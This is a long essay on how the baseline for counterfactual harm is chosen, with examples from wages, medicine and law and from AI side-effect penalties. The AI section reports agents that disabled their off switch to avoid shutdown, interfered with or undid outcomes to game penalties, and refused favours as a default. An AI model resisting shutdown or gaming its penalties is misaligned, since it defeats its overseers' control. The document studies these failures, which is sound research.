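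Even a person's current condition can be ambiguous as a default. *Quantifying Harm* considers a hospital that could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. Its default is that everyone continues in their current state of health, and it concludes that sparing Billy harms nobody. But if the hospital spares him, the patients die, which is worse than their current state. If that state has a utility of 0.3, death 0 and full health 1, sparing Billy harms each patient by 0.3, or 1.5 in total, while killing him does a harm of 1. To get the intended result, the evaluator has to set the patients' default at 0, the expected end of their illness, and keep Billy's at 1.

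### The underpaid worker

In an invented example where mistreatment is common, ten employers each owe their workers 100 for the same job. All ten could pay in full, but only two do, and the other eight pay 90. Utility is measured by pay.

The most common payment (the mode) is 90, and the mean is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 100 = 92. Under the default-utility definition, the harm to a worker who gets 90 is 0 if d is the mode, 2 if d is the mean and 10 if d is the sum owed. The total harm to the eight underpaid workers is 0, 16 or 80, respectively.

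The figures change with the share of employers who underpay, although the worker still gets 90 and is still owed 100:

| Employers who underpay | Harm if d is the mode | Harm if d is the mean | Harm if d is the sum owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 40% | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 60% | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 80% | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If the default is the modal wage, the harm disappears once most employers underpay. If it is the mean wage, the harm to each underpaid worker shrinks steadily as underpayment spreads, because each employer who starts underpaying lowers the mean. If a share q of employers underpay by 10, the harm to each underpaid worker is 10(1 − q), and the average over all workers is 10q(1 − q). This average rises until half of employers underpay and then falls, so conditions would appear to improve to a regulator tracking it, even as the remaining employers began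 to underpay.

Under a statistical default, treatment that is worse than usual can still count as harm. An employer who pays 80 causes a harm of 10 if the default is the mode and 12 if it is the mean. But an employer who pays the full 100 owed counts as conferring a benefit of 10 or 8, even though they have only paid a debt.

The default-action definition gives similar results. If ā is the usual payment of 90, paying 90 does no harm. No employer pays the mean of 92, so it is not anyone's usual behaviour, but the evaluator could take ā to be a policy of copying a randomly chosen employer. The expected harm of paying 90 is then 0.2 × 10 = 2, as with the mean. The two defaults give different results for a payment of 95, which does no harm compared with the mean but has an expected harm of 0.2 × 5 = 1 compared with the random policy.

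The proportions in this example are plausible. The US Department of Labor's *Unfit wages* (2023) reports that a survey of more than 50 garment contractors and manufacturers in Southern California found violations of federal labour law in 80% of investigations. The firms were a random sample, according to the Los Angeles Times (2023), and one of them paid as little as $1.58 an hour. The law also covers matters such as record-keeping, so some violations may not have been underpayments, but breaking the law was still the usual behaviour in that sample.

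According to Immerman, the trouble arises because an agent can do better than the baseline and still do harm if the baseline itself involves harming someone. In Nozick's own example, a slave owner beats a slave every morning, and one day says he will not beat him the next morning if he performs some task. This is an offer by the statistical baseline, since the slave would normally expect a beating, but a threat by the moral baseline. If an evaluator took the owner's usual behaviour as ā in a definition of harm, each morning's beating would count as harmless. The historical baseline gives a better answer here, provided the comparison is with the moment before the beating and not with the previous morning.

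One response is to keep the statistical default and look for the wrong elsewhere. Kiener describes the philosopher David Zimmerman's version of this for coercion, which keeps a statistical baseline but also counts an offer as coercive if the person making it actively prevents the other from being in a better position, for example by offering a badly paid job while blocking all other work. An evaluator could similarly say that the usual wage does no harm but that employers wrong their workers by keeping it low. This position is consistent, but a decision rule that penalises only harm would not count the wrong and would leave the worker underpaid.

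### Whose usual behaviour

The amount of harm depends on the reference class, which so far has been ten employers in one trade. Suppose the region has 190 other employers, all of whom pay in full. Among all 200, the mode is 100 and the mean is 99.6, so the worker who gets 90 is harmed by 10 or 9.6. If the class contains only the past payments of his own employer, who has always paid 90, he is not harmed.

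The same choice arises with real data. A 1999 survey by the US Department of Labor found that 74% of garment businesses in the San Francisco Bay Area complied with the law on pay and hours. The Southern California survey covered the same trade in the same state under the same federal statute, but most businesses there did not comply. Underpaying a worker in Los Angeles is therefore normal by the standards of her city in 2022 but abnormal by those of the Bay Area in 1999.

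Kahneman and colleagues found that people readily switch between reference classes. In one of their questions, a photocopying shop pays its only employee $9 an hour. Unemployment rises, and similar shops start hiring at $7. In one version, the owner cuts the employee's wage to $7, which 83% of respondents called unfair. In another, the employee leaves and the owner hires a replacement at $7, which only 27% called unfair. Respondents seem to have used the existing wage as the default for the current employee and the market rate as the default for the replacement. Kahneman and colleagues observe that disputes are most likely when people can appeal to competing reference points, even if they agree on the general principles of fairness.

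A default based on a person's own past pay also depends on which payments are counted. In another pair of questions, a company either cut wages by 10% or stopped paying an annual bonus of 10%. The workers' total incomes were about average in both versions, but 61% of respondents called the wage cut unfair, compared with only 20% for the loss of the bonus. Losing the bonus is a harm if the default is last year's total income, but not if it is last year's basic wage.

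Choosing the class that best predicts what would happen is sensible for forecasting and might let an evaluator avoid appealing to values, but it tends to excuse people more the more reliably they mistreat others. The best predictor of what a habitual underpayer will pay is usually his own record, and compared with that record, he does no harm by underpaying again. An evaluator who widens the class to include honest employers makes the prediction worse, presumably because she thinks the worker ought to be paid as their workers are.

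The purpose of an inquiry can select the comparison class without a moral judgment. A doctor who wants to know whether a drug has damaged a patient's kidneys may compare them with those of other people the same age, to separate the effect of the drug from that of ageing. She would choose a different class if she were asking how much good a treatment for ageing might do. Northcott accepts this kind of dependence, and lists both moral and statistical norms among the things that make a comparison salient. In his version of the unwatered flowers, the friend who agreed to water them does harm and the Queen of England does not. If the friend were equally negligent every year, how often each of them waters plants would not explain the difference.

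### Drift

The choice of period raises a further problem if the evaluator keeps updating the default and the agent's own behaviour is part of the data. Suppose a large company uses software to set pay. The software estimates the usual wage from recent records and treats a shortfall of up to 2 as too small to matter. To save money, it always uses the full allowance. Let dₜ be the default in round t, xₜ what the software pays and w the share of the records that come from its own payments. The other employers continue to pay the 100 they owe. Then:

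- xₜ = dₜ − 2
- dₜ₊₁ = (1 − w) × 100 + w × xₜ

The recorded harm is dₜ − xₜ = 2 in every round, so the software never exceeds its allowance. Starting from 100, the default moves as follows:

| Rounds completed | Default if w = 0.5 | Default if w = 0.9 | Default if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 99 | 98.2 | 98 |
| 10 | 98.0 | 88.3 | 80 |
| 20 | 98.0 | 84.2 | 60 |
| 50 | 98.0 | 82.1 | 0 |

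As long as w is below 1, the default settles at 100 − 2w/(1 − w), which is 98 for w = 0.5 and 82 for w = 0.9. The other employers' payments limit how far it falls, but they have little effect if the company dominates the records. If w is 1, the default keeps falling. In that case, the recorded harm to a worker over the first ten rounds adds up to 20, while the total shortfall from what he is owed is 2 + 4 + … + 20 = 110.

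The anchor also depends on the other employers ignoring what the software does. If they pay the current default instead of 100, the second equation becomes dₜ₊₁ = dₜ − 2w, and the default falls without limit for any positive w. Even with w at 0.1, it falls by 0.2 a round and reaches 80 after a hundred rounds.

Ecologists call this pattern a shifting baseline. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of researchers took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as the standard, so a long decline looked modest to each generation. Kahneman and colleagues expect something similar in markets. Terms that people at first consider unfair may in time become the reference, because people tend to accept any stable state of affairs once alternatives no longer come readily to mind. In the experiment reported in *What Makes a Price Fair?*, Herz and Taubinsky found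 that employees used to high wages were more likely to regard low wages as unfair.

In the choice between medication and surgery, Beckers and colleagues lower the default once the patient has got used to the medication. If getting used to an illness is enough to lower the default, a hospital can reduce the harm of withholding surgery by withholding it for longer.

Leaving the software's own payments out of the estimate removes the drift only if other employers don't copy them. Freezing the default is more reliable, though a frozen sum of money loses value as prices rise. People may object to this loss less than they should. Kahneman and colleagues found that 62% of respondents thought it unfair for a company in a recession to cut pay by 7% when there was no inflation, but only 22% objected to a 5% raise when inflation was 12%, which reduces purchasing power by about as much. An evaluator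 can adjust for inflation, but she still has to choose the year in which to freeze the default. If she chooses a year when most employers paid in full over a later one when most did not, it is hard to see any reason for her choice except that workers were then getting what they were owed.

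## Defaults taken from duties and entitlements

If an evaluator prefers one year's wages because workers were then getting what they were owed, she could simply use the sum owed as the default. A default of this kind is normative, and it can take two forms:

- Entitled outcome: the default utility d is the utility of the outcome that the person has a right to.
- Required action: the default action ā is what the agent had a duty to do.

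Philosophers used moral baselines for harm long before anyone put them into causal models. Tahzib discusses two influential versions in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*. In 1986 Joseph Raz wrote that people harm others by denying them what they are due, even if the duty was to improve their situation and the failure leaves them no worse off than before. In 1984 Joel Feinberg defined a harm as "a wrongfully set-back interest". On his view, a shop that loses customers to fair competition is not harmed, because the setback is not wrongful.

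### Sorting omissions

Richens and colleagues use required actions to distinguish two cases in which Alice does not hand over a set of golf clubs to Bob. In the first, she is a friend who chooses not to give him the clubs. In the second, she is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid. Let Bob's utility be 1 with the clubs and 0 without them. The equation is the same in both cases, because Bob has the clubs only if Alice hands them over. As a friend, she has no duty to do so, so ā is keeping the clubs and the harm is 0. As a clerk, she does have a duty, so ā is handing them over and the harm is 1. An entitled outcome gives the same results, with d equal to 0 when Bob is a friend and 1 when he is a paying customer.

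The same distinction explains why a doctor who ignores guidelines and leaves a patient to die untreated does a harm of 0.6, while a bystander who walks past does none. Bystanders' duties vary by country, however. English law imposes no general duty to rescue strangers, whereas French criminal law punishes anyone who could safely help a person in danger or call for help but does neither. Suppose calling an ambulance would have brought the patient treatment 1 in time in half of cases. If the default comes from the law, a bystander who walks past does an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 in Paris and none in London.

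Immerman discusses a general version called the moral minimum account. It holds that a person harms someone if they leave that individual worse off than if they had met their obligations and done no more. This works well for cases of neglect. Suppose a man neglects his dog, and would have beaten it if he had not neglected it. The counterfactual comparative account implies that the neglect benefits the dog. On the moral minimum account, the neglect harms the dog because it leaves the dog worse off than the care he owed it would have.

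Duties bind particular people, which makes them hard to represent with a single default utility. Suppose a robber attacks Robin because Robin has no golf club. With a default of 0.5, the robber and Batman, who did not give him one, each count as doing Robin a harm of 0.3. But Robin has a right to be left alone by the robber and no right to Batman's clubs. An evaluator could set a separate default for each man, equal to the utility Robin would have had if that man had done his duty. The robber's default is then 0.5. Batman's is 0.2, because he owed Robin nothing and the robbery would have happened anyway. On these defaults, the robber does a harm of 0.3 and Batman does none. The default-action definition gives the same figures when required actions are the defaults, so the two definitions then differ little.

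### Duties to harm

Immerman's main objection to the moral minimum account is that people sometimes have a duty to harm. An angry dog is about to attack a toddler, and the only way for the child's parent to stop it is to throw a rock, which injures the dog's shoulder. The parent had a duty to throw the rock, so on this account ā is the throw itself and the harm is 0. But Immerman thinks the parent clearly harmed the dog. The account also implies that a fair prison sentence does the prisoner no harm. The guideline drug that causes an allergic reaction raises the same problem.

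Under this account, an act can also count as harmful when it seems harmless. Suppose a man promises his wife that he will do something nice for her parents, and then does slightly less than he promised. The parents' utility would be 0.5 if he did nothing and 0.7 if he kept his promise, and it is 0.6 with what he does. Because the required action is what he promised, he counts as harming them by 0.1, even though they are better off than if he had done nothing.

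Setting the default to the outcome someone is entitled to can work better in both cases. He made the promise to his wife, so her parents may not be entitled to anything, and with d at 0.5 he does not harm them. The parent's duty to the toddler need not cancel the dog's claim to be left uninjured, so d can stay at the utility of an uninjured dog, and the rock counts as harmful. Someone who thinks the dog lost that claim by attacking would lower d and get the opposite verdict.

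Immerman concludes that harm and obligation are independent, and proposes comparing an action with doing nothing to the person. On this "worse than nothing" account, throwing the rock harms the dog, while neglect is very wrong but not a harm. Likewise, the clerk who withholds Bob's clubs wrongs him but does not harm him, because she does nothing to him. Anyone who thinks she obviously harms him will want a different baseline. Risberg and Johansson (2025) argue in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that the proposal also fails when an agent performs several actions at once.

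### The circularity objection

On Mill's harm principle, which lets the state interfere with people only to prevent harm to others, harm helps to determine what people may do. Bradley likewise requires that a definition of harm not presuppose that harming is wrong. Normative defaults seem to reverse this order of explanation. The objection has three premises:

- P1: Facts about harm help to explain what people owe one another.
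- P2: Explanations do not run in circles. If one fact helps to explain another, the second does not help to explain the first.
- P3: With a normative default, what people owe one another helps to explain whether an act is harmful.

These cannot all be true, so anyone who adopts a normative default has to stop using harm to explain duties.

Tahzib illustrates the problem with freedom of conscience. Liberals often say that the state should leave people's beliefs alone because beliefs harm nobody. On Raz's view, they can call beliefs harmless only after showing, by some other argument, that people have a right to believe what they like. Almost any policy could be justified in the same way. If a government owes its citizens protection from their own weakness of will, it harms them by not making them wear seatbelts. A medieval inquisitor could argue that rulers harm their subjects by tolerating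 heresy, because rulers owe their subjects help in reaching heaven. Tahzib excludes the inquisitor by requiring that the underlying moral theory be at least minimally plausible, but then the moral theory determines which policies are justified, and the concept of harm adds little.

In *Harm and Criminalization*, Petersen (2020) draws the same conclusion about criminal law. Defenders of a harm principle use moral theory to narrow which harms the state should prevent, and Petersen argues that the theory can then justify the criminal law without the principle. In *The harm principle*, Holtug (2002) considers both moral and non-moral conceptions of harm and finds that none makes the principle plausible.

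The circularity is worse if the duty that sets the default is itself a duty not to harm. Suppose this is Batman's only duty, and that Robin's utility is 0.6 with the golf clubs and 0.5 without. If the default is to give Robin the clubs, keeping them harms him by 0.1, so Batman has a duty to give them. If the default is to keep the clubs, keeping them does no harm and breaks no duty. Both defaults are consistent with the duty, so the definition does not determine whether Batman harmed Robin. It does not even establish that the robber did wrong, because if robbing Robin is the default, robbing him does no harm and a duty not to harm permits it.

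One solution is to base entitlements on something other than harm. Bob has a right to the golf clubs because he paid for them, and the robber violates Robin's property rights. Raz derives duties from people's interests. Payments, promises or interests then explain duties, and duties explain harm. This gives the definition determinate answers but abandons P1, because the clerk has wronged Bob before anyone works out the harm. The harm still measures how much worse off the breach left Bob. If his utility without the clubs were 0.9, the clerk would have broken the same duty but done a harm of only 0.1.

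Another reply is that people can use harm to apply norms without using it to justify them. Immerman notes that not all the reasons for wanting an account of harm require it to avoid morality. A court that has decided what the defendant should have done still has to work out how much worse off the claimant is because the defendant didn't do it. This reply is a good defence of normative defaults in court, where the duties are already settled, but it does not help a legislator who wants to use harm to decide which duties to impose.

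A legislator could instead use two defaults, much as the American judge Learned Hand did in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Hand reasoned that people should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose a precaution costs $100 and would prevent a 1% chance of a $50,000 loss. The expected loss is $500, so taking the precaution is a duty and becomes the default action ā. The $50,000 loss is measured from the victim's position before the accident, regardless of what anyone owed. Loss in this plain sense helps to explain the duty, and the duty helps to determine harm in the moral sense, so the reasoning is not circular. However, this approach requires two notions of harm, and the plain one has the difficulties of historical or counterfactual baselines.

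### Letting the conversation choose

In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, Norcross (2025) rejects P1. He thinks that fundamental moral theory needs only comparisons between the available options, not the concept of harm. On his contextualist account, to say that an act harmed someone is to say that the act left that person worse off than they would have been under "the appropriate alternative". The appropriate alternative depends on the conversation, including what the speakers think people can reasonably expect of the agent.

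Eggleston, in *Some Acts Really Harm*, instead defends a fixed comparison, which Norcross describes as a comparison with what would have happened if the agent had been inactive or absent. Norcross tests this on a case in which an agent has 100 buttons, numbered 0 to 99, and presses 99. Button 0 causes a victim no pain, each higher button causes more, and pressing nothing is slightly worse for her than pressing 99. If the victim's utility is 0 when the agent presses nothing and 1 − k/100 when he presses button k, then pressing 99 benefits her by 0.01 compared with inactivity but harms her by 0.99 compared with button 0.

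Norcross thinks that pressing button 0 would be the appropriate alternative in almost any conversation, because it is just as easy. Eggleston accepts that the agent benefits the victim but denies that this excuses him. Norcross replies that the benefit then makes no difference to how anyone should judge the choice. He adds that the answer can depend on whether the agent's act is compared with his inactivity or with his absence. If a bystander would have pressed button 0 had the agent not been there, the agent benefits the victim by 0.01 compared with being inactive but harms her by 0.99 compared with being absent.

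Northcott, who also makes harm relative to a comparison, considers Norcross's theory the closest to his own. Views of this kind suggest another answer to the circularity objection. Norms help people choose which question about harm to ask, but the answer depends only on what would have happened. However, people's verdicts still depend on a norm. The friend and the clerk each harm Bob by 1 compared with handing over the clubs, and neither harms him compared with keeping them. People judge the two differently only because they choose a different comparison for each, and they do that because only the clerk has a duty.

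Sinnott-Armstrong, in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, finds it difficult to specify the appropriate alternative. Reasonable people can disagree about it even when discussing the same act. Norcross considers a rescuer who saves seven people from a burning building and could have saved ten at greater risk to himself. One speaker calls this good because saving ten is too much to expect, and another calls it bad because the rescuer could be expected to save ten. Norcross compares them to people who disagree about whether a man is tall because they use different standards of height. That may be enough to explain a disagreement in conversation, but if the families of the other three sue, a judge has to decide which expectation was reasonable.

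### Euthanasia

Beckers and colleagues trace disagreements about euthanasia to different default utilities, but the default matters only if the outcomes have certain utilities. Suppose a doctor ends the life of a patient in great pain, and the only outcomes in the model are an early death, with a utility of 0.3, and living on in pain, with a utility of 0.1. The patient gets the better outcome, so H2 fails and there is no harm, whatever the default. If the two utilities are swapped, euthanasia is harmful for any default d above 0.1. Part of the dispute is therefore about how bad it is to live in such pain, which a default utility cannot represent.

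When the default is a required action, the evaluator has to decide both which outcome is better for the patient and what the doctor's duty is. The table uses the same two utilities, 0.3 for the better outcome and 0.1 for the worse.

| Better for the patient | Doctor's duty | Harm of euthanasia | Harm of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early death | Keep her alive | 0 | 0 |
| Early death | Grant her request | 0 | 0.2 |
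| Living on | Keep her alive | 0.2 | 0 |
| Living on | Grant her request | 0 | 0 |

A breach of duty harms the patient only if it also leaves her worse off. In the first row, a doctor who ends her life breaches a duty but does not harm her. In the second row, a doctor who refuses to end her life harms her. People who agree that an early death would be better for her can therefore still disagree about whether refusing harms her.

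The table leaves out a common legal position, in which an action is permitted but not required. Dutch law, for example, allows doctors to grant such a request under strict conditions but does not oblige them to. Granting and refusing are then both permissible, so no required action can serve as ā, and the evaluator has to choose between them on other grounds.

### The broken arm

Rescues can have the same gap, as when Veronica breaks Betty's arm while saving her from drowning. Betty's utility is again 0 if she drowns, 0.9 with a broken arm and 1 unhurt. If Veronica is a lifeguard, her duty is to rescue Betty with reasonable care. She causes a harm of 0.1 if a careful lifeguard would have avoided the injury, and no harm if every rescue would have broken the arm. If she is a passer-by with no duty to help, ā is leaving Betty in the water, and the rescue causes no harm and a benefit of 0.9.

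The hard case is a passer-by who could easily have avoided the injury. Perhaps she is allowed to stay on the bank but must take care if she goes in. Walking away and rescuing Betty carefully are then both permissible, and she did neither. Her rescue does no harm compared with walking away, but it does a harm of 0.1 compared with a careful rescue.

Anyone who thinks that volunteers take on a duty of care will favour the second comparison. But on that comparison a passer-by who walks away breaks no duty and so counts as doing no harm, while one who clumsily saves Betty's life counts as harming her. Under a rule that subtracts λ times the harm, walking away scores 0 and the clumsy rescue scores 0.9 − 0.1λ, so walking away scores higher if λ is above 9. To avoid discouraging rescuers, American states have passed Good Samaritan laws, which generally protect volunteers from liability for ordinary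 carelessness in an emergency. In effect, these laws make walking away the default.

Shiffrin (2012) observes in *Harm and Its Moral Significance* that preventing harm seems to matter more than providing comparable, and often greater, benefits. If so, it matters whether an evaluator describes the broken arm as a harm of 0.1 or as a benefit of 0.9 that could have been 1.

### Standards set by law

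Legal systems have to settle these comparisons, and negligence law does so by using a required action. A claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and thereby caused damage. Courts normally test causation by asking what would have happened if the defendant had met that standard, so the default action ā is careful conduct.

In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*, a 1968 English case, a night watchman went to hospital vomiting after drinking tea. The doctor on duty sent him away without examining him, and he died of arsenic poisoning. The judge found the doctor negligent but the hospital not liable, because proper care would not have saved the man. The default-action definition is consistent with this ruling, since it gives a harm of 0.

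The standard of care depends partly on what usually happens. Under an English rule from 1957, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their colleagues accepts. But courts can find a common practice inadequate. In 1997 the House of Lords held that judges may reject medical opinion that has no logical basis. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm. With working radios, they would have heard the forecast and avoided it. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

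Product liability law in the European Union takes its default from an entitlement. Directive 2024/2853, which covers software as well as physical goods, treats a product as defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is "entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The relevant expectations are those of the public at large rather than the particular victim. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so the default is not the best available alternative. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under a 1985 directive that also refers to the safety a person is entitled to expect.

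People can be entitled to more than anyone is able to provide. In 2001 the English High Court applied the 1985 test to patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to screen for it. The judge still held that the public was entitled to expect uninfected blood.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines a normative default with a statistical one. It requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make road safety better than it would be without the vehicles. Suppose that over a certain distance human drivers as a whole injure 10 people, careful and competent drivers would injure 6, and a self-driving vehicle injures 8. Replacing human drivers with such vehicles would prevent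 2 injuries, which meets the second aim, but the vehicles would cause 2 more injuries than the first aim allows.

In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. The Act contains no figure for how safe a careful and competent driver is, so whoever applies the standard to a machine has to supply one.

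## Defaults set by designers

A stipulated default is a baseline that applies because a designer or evaluator chose it and wrote it into a system or its tests. Anyone who puts a number on careful and competent driving has to make such a choice, because neither accident records nor the wording of the law settles the number. A stipulated default may have the same content as a statistical or normative one. For example, a designer could stipulate last year's average injury rate, but that figure would be the baseline because the designer chose that year and that statistic.

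Much of what researchers know about stipulated defaults comes from work in the late 2010s on side effects in reinforcement learning, which trains a program, called an agent, to collect as much reward as possible. A designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room may forget to penalise it for breaking a vase on the way. Instead of listing everything that could go wrong, researchers tried a general penalty for disturbing the environment. In the version that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe, the agent receives at each step:

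reward − β × deviation from a baseline state

The weight β works like harm aversion, but the deviation need not depend on what is good for anyone. Krakovna and colleagues' own measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states, compared with the baseline. Breaking a vase scores highly because the agent can no longer reach any state with an intact vase. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the change in the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, which can even be random. With either measure, the designer still has to choose the baseline.

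### The starting state

The simplest baseline is the state of the environment when the agent began. It works if nothing else changes, but Turner and colleagues note that it can penalise the agent even when a clock's hands move.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the starting state as a baseline in a small simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can take a route that knocks the dish off the belt or an equally short route that doesn't. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the dish is uneaten. The agent is penalised for this loss relative to the starting state, so it knocks the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty.

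This behaviour is called interference. Agents trained with relative reachability or with Turner and colleagues' measure consistently interfered, whereas an agent with no penalty usually left the sushi alone. Immerman objected that before-and-after comparisons confuse the effects of an action with everything else that happens. Here the same confusion gives the agent a reason to stop other people's changes.

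### Doing nothing from the start

The inaction baseline is the state the environment would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would also eat the sushi if the agent did nothing, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

The inaction baseline causes trouble when doing nothing leads to a bad result. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Under the inaction baseline the vase is broken, so keeping it intact is a deviation. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step the vase stays intact after it would have broken. If the vase stays safe for 15 such steps, the agent's total is 50 − 15 = 35. If the agent collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt, so that it breaks after 3 such steps, the total is 50 − 3 = 47. Undoing one's own effects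 like this is called offsetting, and agents trained with most of the penalties did it.

The default-action definition of harm would not encourage offsetting here, even with the same default. Saving the vase does no harm because it leaves the owner better off than if the agent had done nothing. The side-effect penalty measures only how much two states differ, so it doesn't account for which one is better.

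Counting only losses in what the agent can reach solves only part of the problem. One version of relative reachability ignores gains and any change that the agent could reverse. It passed the vase test, since the agent could always put the vase back. But in a test where the agent would be shut down if it did nothing, this version led it to disable its off switch. Disabling the switch did not count as a loss, because the agent can reach more when it is on than when it is off. Agents that were also penalised for gains left the switch alone. With the inaction baseline, none of the penalties passed all four of Krakovna and colleagues' tests.

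### Doing nothing from the present step on

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the actual outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. An agent rewarded for taking a vase off a belt is then penalized only once, at the step when it removes the vase. After that, the baseline contains an intact vase, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it.

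The table shows how agents did with the main version of relative reachability.

| Baseline | Left the sushi alone | Kept the vase safe |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes |
| Inaction from the start | Yes | No |
| Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes |

A single step is too short to reveal delayed effects. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so disabling it immediately makes little difference to its prospects. At the discount rate used in their experiments, the penalty for doing so is 1, compared with 250 if the alternative were shutdown. They propose predicting what would happen over several steps if the agent did nothing further, both after the action and after inaction.

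Prediction creates a different problem, which *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) illustrates with a car. The agent accelerates towards its destination. If it did nothing more, the car would run a red light and hit a pedestrian, so the acceleration incurs a penalty whether or not the agent brakes later. Once the car is moving, however, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome. Driving on then incurs no further penalty, and braking may incur one for departing from the default.

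If an evaluator used this baseline as the default action in a definition of harm, driving into the pedestrian would not count as harm, because that is what happens if the agent does nothing from that moment on. The agent's earlier action has shifted the default, much as the pay-setting software lowered the usual wage by paying less.

Braking is a desirable form of offsetting. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) try to separate good offsetting from bad. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it, because the door was opened only so that the agent could leave. But if the agent's task was to rescue a vase, it should not break the vase afterwards, because the purpose was to keep it intact. They suggest using a causal graph to identify the consequences of reaching the goal and forbidding the agent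 to undo them. This requires a clear goal state, which many tasks lack, and they regard the general problem as unsolved.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues point out that at almost any moment on a winding road, a car will crash if the driver does nothing. If an agent's actions are compared with that crash, it has no reason to avoid spilling coffee over the seats, because the spill adds no damage. Moving the comparison back to the start doesn't necessarily help, since Lindner and colleagues note that an agent may take over a car that is already moving.

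Designers have nevertheless kept the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for two reasons that Turner and colleagues gave. The baseline doesn't penalise one action repeatedly, and it doesn't penalise inaction.

Researchers have also applied side-effect penalties to agents built on large language models. *LCO* (2026) scores each action's potential side effects and subtracts that score from the action's contribution to the task. The formula has no term for a baseline, so any comparison is implicit in the score. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) penalises agents for granting favours that harm an absent team. An agent that refuses every favour incurs no penalty, so refusal is in effect the default. Among favours designed as traps, the penalty reduced the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the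 share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the requesting teams' success rate fell by the same amount.

### A trusted earlier policy

Where doing nothing is unsafe, a designer can choose a policy that people already trust as the default, such as staying in lane and slowing down. Lindner and colleagues suggest having experts write this policy, but warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible. An organisation replacing an existing system could use the old system's behaviour instead.

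A trusted policy may be safe but not very useful. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, assume that their baseline action causes no loss. When they tested their method on programming tasks, the baseline was a coding agent's least thorough attempt, in which they never told the agent to include a security flaw. They did tell it to include one in about half of its most thorough attempts. The baseline solved 12% of the tasks, compared with 29% for the most thorough attempt. With each of four different baselines, the rate of flawed code stayed within 1.1 percentage points of the target. But their method adjusts the weight of the penalty to meet the target, so this does not show that the four baselines were equally good.

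The earlier policy may also be harmful, and a new system that copies its mistakes would then count as harmless by comparison. If each release becomes the default for the next, small losses can add up, as the pay-setting software's cuts did.

### The human's unaided choice

Another possible default is what people would have done without the system. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines baseline value as the expected value if nobody deploys the agent. This baseline includes the improvements people would have made themselves.

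The example environment is a grid on which some positions are better than others, and people gradually move towards the best one. Staying at the present position would be worth about 4.1. Further human activity adds about 3.7, so the baseline value is 7.8. An agent that achieved a value of 5 would improve on the starting state, but the result would be 2.8 worse than if people had carried on alone.

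Marklund and colleagues define orthogonal value as the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. They call an agent's performance η-catastrophic if it loses at least a share η of the difference between baseline and orthogonal value. Orthogonal value is 0 in this example, so the agent that achieves 5 loses 2.8/7.8, or about 36%, of that difference.

If the default for a system that gives advice is what the human would have chosen unaided, harm depends on who receives the advice. Suppose a system recommends treatment 2, which cures 80% of patients and kills 20%. The expected harm of following the advice is 0.16 if the doctor would otherwise have given treatment 1, 0.10 if the doctor would have given no treatment, and 0 if the doctor would have given treatment 2 anyway. By this standard, a system that always recommends what its user would have chosen anyway does no harm, however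 bad the user's judgement.

The default may also become harder to estimate over time. Once doctors have relied on a system for years, there may be few recent records of what they choose without it, and their unaided judgement may have got worse. An evaluator could record their choices before the system is introduced and use them as a fixed default, but that default could become outdated as medical knowledge changes.

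### Recent work that takes the default as given

More recent research on counterfactual harm has focused on estimating harm once someone has chosen a default. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much outsiders can infer about the harm an AI system expects its decisions to cause. They treat the system as if it chose decisions by maximising expected utility in an internal causal model. They also assume the model is grounded, meaning it correctly predicts the probabilities of each decision's outcomes in the environment where people observe the system.

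They use the default-action definition, with each decision either succeeding or failing. The expected harm of a decision d is then the probability that a default decision d₀ would have succeeded where d fails. Success rates alone don't determine this probability, so Bellot and colleagues derive a range for it. Their printed formula seems to use the success rate of d where it should use the failure rate. If both decisions always succeed, for example, the harm is 0 by definition but the formula gives 1. With the failure rate in its place, and with p and p₀ as the success rates of d and d₀, the range is:

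max(0, p₀ − p) ≤ expected harm ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p)

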